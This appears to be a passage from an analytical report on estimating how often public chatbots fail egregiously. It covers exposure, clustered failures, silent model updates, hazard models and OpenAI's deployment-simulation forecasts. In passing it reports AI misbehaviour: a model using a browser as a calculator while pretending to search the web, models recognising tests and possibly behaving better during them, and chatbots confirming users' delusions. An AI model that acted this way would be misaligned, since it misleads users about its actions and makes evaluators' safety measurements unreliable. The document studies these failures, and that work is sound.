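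Failures of obscure products may get onto a list only if somebody looks for them. In November 2026 the BBC tested an AI plush toy for children aged three, and the toy answered a question about sex with a reply meant for a self-harm crisis. Nobody could find out who makes the toy, according to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026). It may have given other children equally bad answers, but there is no company log or post-mortem to check.

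### A hundred times the users

The table also has little information about how much people used each chatbot before it failed. Its only real measure of exposure is Tay's tweet count, which covers the whole run, not just the time before Tay failed. Microsoft gave the number of countries in the Bing preview but not the number of testers.

That matters because the mean time to first failure is 1/(Kp) days, where K is here the number of conversations a day. A service with a hundred times the users therefore has its first failure a hundred times sooner, on average. The table below compares two services that run the same model. Each user has one conversation a day, and one conversation in 10 million fails egregiously. The last two rows also assume that the press reports one failure in 1,000 at the small service and one in 10 at the famous one.

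| | Small service | Famous service |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Mean time to first failure | 1,000 days | 10 days |
| Chance of a failure in the first 30 days | 3% | 95% |
| Share of failures that reach the press | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Mean time to first reported failure | 1 million days | 100 days |

The models are equally reliable, but the famous service gets its first bad headline 10,000 times sooner. If its owner made the model ten times safer, the first failure would come after 100 days on average, still ten times sooner than at the small service.

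Real services can be larger than either. In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, from the App Store after press reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children. Talkie had 11 million monthly users at the time, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). If each user had one conversation a month, a failure rate of one in 10 million conversations would produce about one egregious conversation a month. Knowing that a service of this size has failed at least once is therefore weak evidence about its failure rate, and knowing the number of failures would be much more informative.

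### Rare failures and sudden ones

The calculation above assumes that every conversation carries the same small risk of failure. Bing's failures came closest to fitting this assumption, since they occurred in different conversations and most testers had none. But the risk wasn't equal, because Microsoft linked the failures to long sessions, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

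Failures that affect few users are hard to confirm. In a mild example from August 2026, some users of Grok's website began getting paragraphs of gibberish. According to Syzov (2026), TechCrunch reporters could not reproduce the problem, which probably affected only a small group, and Grok's account on X pointed to a status page that showed every service working.

Grok's 2025 failures were different because they began for everyone at about the same time, after a change to the chatbot. Such a change makes the failure rate jump, and on any sizeable service the first failure follows almost at once. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 replies an hour and a bad update makes 1 percent of them egregious. The first bad reply will come after six minutes on average, or after about four seconds on a service a hundred times larger. In both cases the chatbot would seem to have failed as soon as the update went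 live, so the date of the first failure mostly reflects when somebody made the change.

Popularity still affects the damage. If the update stayed live for 16 hours, as xAI's did in July, the smaller service would send 160 egregious replies and the larger one 16,000. For failures of this kind, it is more useful to know how often a company ships a bad change and how long it takes to undo one. xAI's two bad changes were 54 days apart, and the first lasted a few hours. But we can't calculate a rate from two changes that made the news, because xAI has not said how many others it made without incident.

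It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. xAI blamed the July 2025 failure on the restored instructions, in which case removing them should have solved the problem. Musk instead blamed the underlying language model. On 12 July, after several hours of trying to fix Grok's behaviour by rewriting its prompt, he wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, the update made an existing tendency much more visible, and Grok could have produced similar replies, though less often, before the update and after xAI reversed it.

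## When does a chatbot have a stable failure rate?

Grok's failure rate jumped overnight in July 2025, so an average for the whole month would describe neither the days before the update nor the 16 hours after it. A single mean time between failures describes a system only under four conditions:

- The system stays the same.
- The operational profile stays the same, meaning that the same kinds of message arrive in the same proportions.
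- Failures are independent, so one does not make another more likely.
- Whoever is counting detects every failure.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives a similar list of conditions for industrial software and insists that assessors apply it strictly, because even a tiny departure can ruin an estimate. Public chatbots violate all four conditions. For example, not every failure is detected, because graders miss some and many users never report them.

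### The system keeps changing

A chatbot consists of a model, a system prompt, filters, search tools and the hardware that runs them, and a company can change any of these without changing the product's name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding tool in spring 2026. On 4 March the company reduced how much reasoning the tool did by default, and on 7 April it reversed this. An update on 26 March contained a bug that made the model lose track of its earlier reasoning, which engineers fixed on 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse, and removed it on 20 April.

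Someone who used Opus 4.6 for all 47 days would have gone through five configurations. The problems in this period affected quality and were not egregious, but a failure rate averaged over those weeks would have mixed five different systems. Each change also affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

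Developers change models without renaming them. The version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025 (Willison, 2025). OpenAI began rolling back one update on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please, which the company said could raise safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months. It also covers seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API, the interface through which other software uses a model. None of them disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was running at any given time.

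Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first fragments of its reply and looked for sudden, lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a year-long measurement of one endpoint would have a 58 percent chance (1 − e^(−0.86)) of including at least one change.

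That figure is only a rough guide to chatbots. Most of the suspected changes affected models with publicly available weights, and the researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot show whether a change affected safety. But it covers only the API, so it misses any separate changes the company makes to a chatbot's system prompt or filters.

Even one version of a model can behave differently on different machines. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the infrastructure faults of August and September 2025 affected them at different rates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one fault, a routing error, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Two people asking the same question in that hour could have faced different risks of failure.

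### What people ask changes too

A chatbot's failure rate could change even if the company froze the chatbot completely, because the mix of conversations can change. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits among the things that alter this mix. They found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one deployment of a model than between adjacent deployments, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

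A new use can raise a chatbot's failure rate substantially even if it is rare. Suppose a chatbot produces one egregious reply per million turns. If users start making a new kind of request in one turn out of 10,000, and one in a hundred of those requests gets an egregious reply, the failure rate will double.

Ladkin gives an industrial example. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. A supplier's records of past use will usually not include that combination. If a new customer's data occasionally includes it, the program will fail, however many trouble-free hours the supplier has logged.

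Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An operator who measures a chatbot's failure rate among office workers therefore can't assume the rate will be the same among teenagers.

### Failures that arrive together

Users copy prompts from one another. If someone posts a prompt that produces an egregious reply one time in five, and 500 people try it that evening, the service will have about 100 failures. The operator may block the prompt overnight and have none the next day. Attackers who then change their prompts make the failures even less independent. A faulty update also clusters failures, without any copying, as when xAI's July 2025 update changed how Grok interpreted users' posts across X.

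Clustering can greatly change the wait for the first failure without changing the average failure rate. Suppose two services each average ten egregious replies a month. The failures are independent at one service, while at the other they come in bursts of 100 that occur at random about once every ten months.

| | Independent failures | Bursts of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per month | 10 | 10 |
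| Average wait for the first failure | 3 days | 10 months |
| Chance of a month without failures | 1 in 22,000 | 90% |
| Chance of six months without failures | Practically zero | 55% |

An operator who watched the second service for six months would probably see no failures and might conclude that it was far safer than the first.

Failures also cluster within a conversation. In March 2026, a change to Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so a single break could degrade every later response.

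Ladkin discusses the equivalent problem in operating systems. A system microseconds from an inevitable crash is much more likely to fail than one that has just started, so its failures cannot have the constant hazard of an exponential distribution. One remedy is to treat each run from start-up to shut-down as a single trial. For a chatbot, each trial would be a whole conversation, which fails if it contains an egregious reply.

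But Ladkin doubts that this makes the statistics valid for an operating system, because the exact sequence of inputs in one run will almost never occur again, so nobody could show that future inputs will be identical to past ones. Requiring identical inputs seems too strict for chatbots. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote without finding two identical voters, as long as the sample is random and the electorate doesn't change. Likewise, if future conversations come from the same mix as past ones, an operator can estimate a failure rate even though no conversation will recur exactly.

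A more serious difficulty is that the trials have to start from the same state. Ladkin mentions that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, so some data carries over from the previous run. Some chatbots also store facts about a user from earlier conversations, and a false or disturbing memory could affect many later conversations.

### A misleading average when nothing changes

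Suppose now that the chatbot and its users stay the same and no failure influences another. In 99 percent of conversations, each turn has a one-in-a-million chance of an egregious failure. In the other 1 percent, perhaps those with users in a crisis, the chance is one in a hundred. The average chance per turn is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

If every turn were a fresh draw from this mix, the mean time to failure would be 1/0.000101, or about 9,900 turns. But a conversation about a crisis usually remains one. If each conversation keeps its own rate, the safe ones would last a million turns on average and the risky ones 100, so the mean over conversations is

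0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 990,000 turns

The two means differ a hundredfold, although the chance of failing on the first turn is the same in both cases.

The larger figure is correct as an average, but an operator whose conversations are short would greatly underestimate failures by treating it as the mean of a constant hazard. If every conversation ended after ten turns, about one in 1,035 would contain a failure, whereas a constant hazard with a mean of 990,000 turns implies one in 99,000. The smaller figure implies one in 990, which is close to the true rate. For conversations of 500 turns, however, it implies that 4.9 percent will fail, when the true share is 1.0 percent. The estimate is too high because nearly all the risky conversations have had their first failure by then, and the safe ones rarely fail.

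The hazard at turn t, among conversations that have not yet failed, is

h(t) = [w₁p₁(1 − p₁)^(t−1) + w₂p₂(1 − p₂)^(t−1)] / [w₁(1 − p₁)^(t−1) + w₂(1 − p₂)^(t−1)]

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of safe and risky conversations at the start, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of failing at each turn.

| Turn | Share of surviving conversations that are risky | Hazard per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.1 |
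| 100 | 0.37% | 3.8 |
| 500 | 0.007% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004% | 0.10 |

The hazard falls about sixtyfold by turn 500 because the risky conversations have dropped out of the calculation, not because any conversation has become safer. A developer who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the model behaves better as a conversation goes on.

Researchers have faced a similar puzzle with AI agents. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* hypothesizes that agents have a constant hazard, like radioactive atoms. An agent that had already worked for an hour would then have the same median time left before failing as one that had just started. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this idea but later abandoned it, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he credits a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) of data from METR, which measures how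 long a task AI models can complete.

Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, which means the hazard drops by 60 percent each time the task becomes ten times longer.

This decline doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards would produce the same pattern. Hamilton warns that the data cannot separate a task's length from its difficulty. The data also provide little evidence about very reliable performance. The Weibull distribution and METR's curve fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. But according to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time is a twentieth as long under the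 Weibull as under METR's curve. Egregious failures are much rarer than one in a hundred, so the choice of curve could matter even more for them.

### More careful failure rates

Operators can replace the single average with a model that relaxes one or more of the conditions. Each such model makes its own assumptions and needs more data.

| Method | What it assumes | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
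| Separate rates by version and type of use | The rate is constant within each combination | A log of every change, with failures and exposure for each combination |
| A rate that varies over time | Failures are independent, and the rate follows a curve that analysts can estimate | The time of each failure, and exposure over time |
| A rate that is itself random | Conversations draw their rates from one distribution, which doesn't change | Many conversations, preferably including what happened after the first failure |
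| Counts of clusters | Clusters are independent, and analysts can tell which failures belong together | The cause of each failure, and the size of each cluster |

Separate failure rates for each type of use are the easiest to understand. They also let an operator recalculate the overall rate when the mix of uses changes, unless the new mix includes a type of use that nobody has measured.

Dividing failures by version and type of use quickly leaves too few in each group to estimate a rate precisely. If an operator divides 30 failures among six versions and five types of use, each combination has one failure on average. For a count of 30 independent failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is roughly 20 to 43. For a count of one, it is about 0.03 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is around 200 times the lowest.

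The operator could pool data from versions that behave alike. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing risk in language-model systems, suggests running consecutive versions on a fixed set of requests and measuring how often the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing to answering. This comparison can reveal an unannounced policy change, but if both versions answer, it misses differences in what they say. It is also too coarse for rare failures. If the failure rate rose from one to ten per million, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests would still produce about 0.1 failures on average after the rise.

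Outsiders have a harder task. All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned models through their APIs, so researchers could in principle test one version at a time. However, six of the companies' terms restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage this. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log changes to system prompts, filters and other components within a fixed period. Researchers would then at least know when to start a new count.

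A rate that varies smoothly may suit a seasonal pattern better than separate counts. The usual model is a non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which failures remain independent but the failure rate λ(t) changes over time. The expected number of failures between times a and b is the area under λ(t), and

P(no failure between a and b) = e^(−∫λ(t)dt), with the integral running from a to b

Suppose a service averages one egregious failure a week for most of the year and four a week in December. The chance of a week without failures is 37 percent in most months but only 2 percent in December. The operator also needs to know how many turns the service handles, because if December brings four times as many, the failure rate per turn hasn't changed.

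Estimating how a failure rate changes over time takes many failures. One failure in one week and four in the next would be poor evidence of a rise, because five failures would split at least that unevenly 37.5 percent of the time if the rate were constant. Musa and Ackerman fitted a changing rate to 98 failures from a software test in which programmers were fixing faults as they went. Their best estimate of the current rate was 0.85 failures per hour of processor time, with confidence limits of 0.47 and 1.47. A chatbot with two known egregious failures provides far less data.

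When conversations differ in ways the operator cannot observe, it may be better to treat the failure rate as random. A common choice is the gamma distribution, which gives a hazard of a/(b + t) at turn t, where a and b describe how the rates vary. With a = 0.01 and b = 100, the hazard starts at 10 per 100,000 turns, almost the same as in the two-group example. By turn 500 it has fallen only sixfold, compared with sixtyfold in that example. The average risk at the start therefore does not determine the later risk, and an operator needs data from long conversations to choose between the two models.

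Later failures in the same conversation can help show whether some conversations are riskier than others. In the two-group example, a conversation that fails on its first turn is almost certainly one of the risky ones, so its chance of failing again on the next turn is about 98 times the average. The same pattern could arise if the bad reply itself made further failures more likely. To tell the two explanations apart, the operator could rerun the opening messages many times in fresh sessions. If some openings often lead to failures and others almost never do, the conversations differed in risk before any bad reply.

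A single faulty update or copied prompt can cause many failures, so it is natural to count clusters of failures rather than individual ones. If 200 failures came from four bad updates, treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 7 percent of the failure rate. With only four independent events, the standard error is at least 50 percent. The operator should still record the size of each cluster, because the damage depends on it.

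Deciding which failures belong in the same cluster requires judgment. Grok's failures in May and July 2025 had different immediate causes, but both followed changes to its instructions. They form two clusters if we count each bad change separately, but arguably one if the underlying cause was weak control over such changes.

Despite these complications, a failure rate is still well defined for a named version, operational profile, period and definition of failure. An operator might report that from 3 to 31 May, one combination of model, system prompt and filters produced 12 egregious replies in 40 million turns of ordinary consumer traffic, or 0.03 per 100,000 turns, counted under a published definition and after human review. If the replies came from five separate causes, the operator should report that too.

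The same figures give an average of one failure per 3.3 million turns for May. To use that average as a forecast for June, the operator would have to argue that the chatbot and the traffic will stay much the same. A new system prompt on 1 June would be a reason to start a separate count.

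## How often do chatbots misbehave in ordinary use?

The most detailed published rates come from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues ran a grader on about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.4. The table gives the rates for five of their 20 categories, and its last column is 100,000 divided by the rate.

| Misbehaviour | Flagged replies per 100,000 turns | Average turns to the first |
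|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 310 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1,600 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 8,100 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 5.2 | 19,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 27,000 |

Someone who sends ten messages a day would take more than seven years to reach 27,000 turns, while a service with 25 million turns a day would reach that number in about 93 seconds. These averages are calculated as if every turn were equally risky, but somebody who never mentions self-harm would wait much longer than 27,000 turns for a bad reply about it.

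The self-harm rate also rests on few cases. It corresponds to about 26 flagged replies in 700,000, so given chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly one in 18,000 turns to one in 41,000. Grader mistakes add to the uncertainty, and the categories do not separate mild cases from egregious ones.

The sample leaves out much of ChatGPT's traffic. It covers only "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, the Enterprise version, the coding tool Codex and the API. People may prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and if so, the sample contains too few of the conversations most likely to go badly wrong. The researchers list no exclusion for people trying to provoke bad replies, so the sample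 probably includes some of them.

### Forecasting the rates before release

OpenAI needed these figures to check a set of forecasts. It had made them with deployment simulation, a method that estimates how often a new model will misbehave by replaying real conversations. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
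2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list.
4. Freeze the grading instructions and count each misbehaviour. Its rate in the sample is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 in January whether to stop taking a medicine, five turns into a conversation about side effects. The researchers would keep the conversation through that question and have GPT-5.4 answer it. The simulation ends with that answer, so it cannot show how the user would have reacted or whether GPT-5.4 would have made things worse later. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

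Developers more often test new models on difficult prompts, but the results are a poor measure of ordinary failure rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 produced disallowed content on 17.8 percent of a set of difficult harassment prompts, which OpenAI had built around cases that earlier models handled badly. For conversations representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI forecast disallowed harassment content in 0.056 percent of turns, without its other safety filters. Anyone who took the first figure as the ordinary failure rate would expect harassment after about six turns, rather than the roughly 1,800 implied by the forecast.

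Models can also often recognize a test, and may behave better during one. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess whether conversations were tests or real use. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of conversations from traditional evaluations. The traditional evaluations often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

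The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for all 20 categories on 6 March, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not strictly before release.

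### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three newer models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, if the forecast wait is 27,000 turns, the actual wait could be 18,000 or 40,000, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

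The high correlation is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because using the previous model's rates as the forecast would probably also produce one. The rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 turns, and common misbehaviours mostly stay common from one model to the next.

Predicting which misbehaviours will become more or less common is a harder test for the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared it with the difficult prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these 27 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), while the difficult prompts got it right in 7 (54 percent), which is about chance. Across all the tracked categories, including the dishonest behaviours for which there were no difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 84 percent of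 the cases with changes that large.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the difficult extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, but the actual failure rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 turns to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. A model can evidently pass every difficult prompt in a category and still fail dozens of times in a million ordinary turns.

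Overall, however, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The blinded forecasts had at first looked better than GPT-5.2's rates, partly because someone had entered its rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error removed the apparent advantage.

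Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did well on large changes. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. That is a fair defence, since an operator mainly wants warning of large changes. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so an operator can't choose the better method for each category.

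The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. An operator relying on the forecast would have expected the first case after about 59,000 turns, but the true average was 2,800. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

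To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation's set-up. The set-up explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

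Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT over these releases. The automated search in step 3 would have found it in GPT-5.1 before release, but this is a single success, achieved in hindsight with a fairly common behaviour. The same search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which the researchers take as evidence that no new misbehaviour occurs in more than about 0.003 percent of replies. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

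Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and contact other systems, and letting an unreleased model do so could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI used another language model to imitate those systems' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A GPT-5.4 judge then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had little information. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses.

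These coding tests used a severity scale from 0 to 4, which the ChatGPT categories lack. In OpenAI's reported run for GPT-5.5, about 0.01 percent of final turns reached level 3 and none reached level 4. The first level 3 case would therefore come after about 10,000 sessions on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again includes forecasts from simulated internal coding traffic.

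### Changes within one deployment

A forecast can be accurate on average but wrong for a particular week. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when the next model replaced it. For the categories that varied most, however, Williams and colleagues found that the change between models was larger than the weekly variation.

OpenAI adjusted the chatbot while each model was in use, so the weekly variation does not prove that users' prompts matter more than the choice of model.

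Chance probably contributes too. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over the 14 weeks they cover, each week had about 14,000. At GPT-5's self-harm rate of 5.6 per 100,000 turns, each week would average 0.8 flagged replies. One week could easily have none and the next have two, even if neither the model nor its users changed. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually small samples, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also left GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because its data covered too short a period.

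They recommend replaying the most recent conversations available. They had used a longer period for these forecasts, hoping to even out seasonal habits.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, instead of ChatGPT's private ones. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. OpenAI took 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with those in real use.

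Estimates from WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when OpenAI used its own recent conversations. They were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old and were held with much weaker models by people who knew that strangers might read them.

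Individual estimates can still be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's version of the test, which covered five models, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the estimated wait is 27,000 turns, the real wait could therefore be anywhere from about 2,500 to 300,000. Sample size also limits the estimates, because the lowest nonzero rate that can be measured in 100,000 replies is 1 per 100,000 turns.

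WildChat is least accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as inventing search results or claiming to work in the background. Errors for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll put in this group were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting, so there was little opportunity for false claims about tools. However, WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate.

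The test shows that WildChat gives useful estimates for OpenAI's models. It may work less well for other companies' models because its conversations were with ChatGPT. Other developers could check this by comparing WildChat estimates with their own private data.

Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four companies on WildChat. Their ranking agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether WildChat reveals a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations or Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary mistakes. In the second case, we could learn little about egregious failures from either ranking.

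### How many users are in distress, and how many get a bad answer

Some of the most widely quoted figures on chatbots and mental health describe users rather than the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of distress, and separately reports how much less often ChatGPT gave undesired replies after an update to GPT-5.

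| Sign of distress | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

For a service with 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people, but this is not the number who got a dangerous answer. The failure rate is the share of messages that show distress multiplied by the share of those messages that get a bad reply. If 50 in 100,000 messages show suicidal thoughts and the chatbot answers 2 percent of them badly, the failure rate is 1 per 100,000 messages.

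OpenAI reported a 65 percent fall in the failure rate but not the rate itself, so the fall could have been from 20 percent to 7 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. It also reported that the updated model met its standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. However, OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 9 percent would therefore probably be much too high as an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

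The later study doesn't fill the gap either. Williams and colleagues found 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5 between August and November 2025. We can't divide this by OpenAI's figure of 50 suicidal messages per 100,000 and conclude that ChatGPT answered 11 percent of them badly, because the two projects used different definitions, and a reply can give unsafe information about self-harm to a user who has shown no sign of distress. The 5.6 figure also covers only the Thinking model and part of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI listed no exclusions with its distress figures, so it is unclear how far the two sets of traffic overlap.

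Even the share of users in distress is uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more real cases, and says small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. Its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) likewise estimates first how many conversations of a certain kind take place each month, then how many of these get an undesired response. To do this for the whole industry, it assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. It also notes that incident databases rarely include individual bad replies unless they led to physical harm, so these databases are a poor source for either number.

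### Conversations that distort a user's judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured users' vulnerability and Claude's behaviour in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. In roughly one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In about one in 1,300 (0.076 percent), Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or giving fabricated information.

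Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers first used a small model to filter out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. In validation tests, this filter kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Software accounted for about 40 percent of the traffic, which lowered the overall rate.

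"Potential" includes cases in which nothing bad happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it wrote in ways that did not reflect their own values, and often said they regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who are harmed may not come back to tell the chatbot.

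Claude's rate of 0.076 percent is 76 per 100,000 conversations, while OpenAI's rate of 5.2 per 100,000 for reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia counts turns, so the two aren't directly comparable. If ChatGPT conversations averaged ten turns, and none contained more than one such reply, OpenAI's rate would be 52 per 100,000 conversations. The remaining difference could easily come from the Claude study's wider definition, which includes fabricated information.

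User complaints would be a poor way to find these failures. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, people may have become more open about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

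### Why some studies find much higher rates

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a high-risk reply in about 22 percent of health conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to February 2026, and picked out 15,555 conversations about health. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score each reply from 1 to 7 for safety, and counted a conversation as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower.

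A score of 3 means only "somewhat unsafe", and one of the most common problems was not referring the user to a professional. Between 4 and 6 percent of health conversations, depending on the country, contained a reply with the lowest score, which would be closer to an egregious failure. However, no clinician checked the scores.

Health made up 7.7 percent of the donated conversations, so the high-risk health conversations alone came to about 1,700 per 100,000 conversations of all kinds. This is far higher than most of OpenAI's rates, partly because OpenAI's list of 20 misbehaviours has no category for dangerous medical advice. Recommending the wrong dose, for example, would not count towards any of the rates for disallowed content.

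Depending on the country, 52 to 62 percent of users who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. These users averaged 21 health conversations each. If everyone had had exactly 21, each with an independent 22 percent chance of being high-risk, more than 99 percent would have had at least one high-risk conversation. The real share is lower because some people asked much more often than others, and probably because some asked riskier questions.

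Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also rescored 5,657 conversations using what each person had told ChatGPT earlier. About a quarter of those first scored as low-risk were now scored as high-risk. Exercise advice that suits most people, for instance, may be dangerous for someone who has mentioned recent surgery. A grader who sees one conversation at a time will miss such failures.

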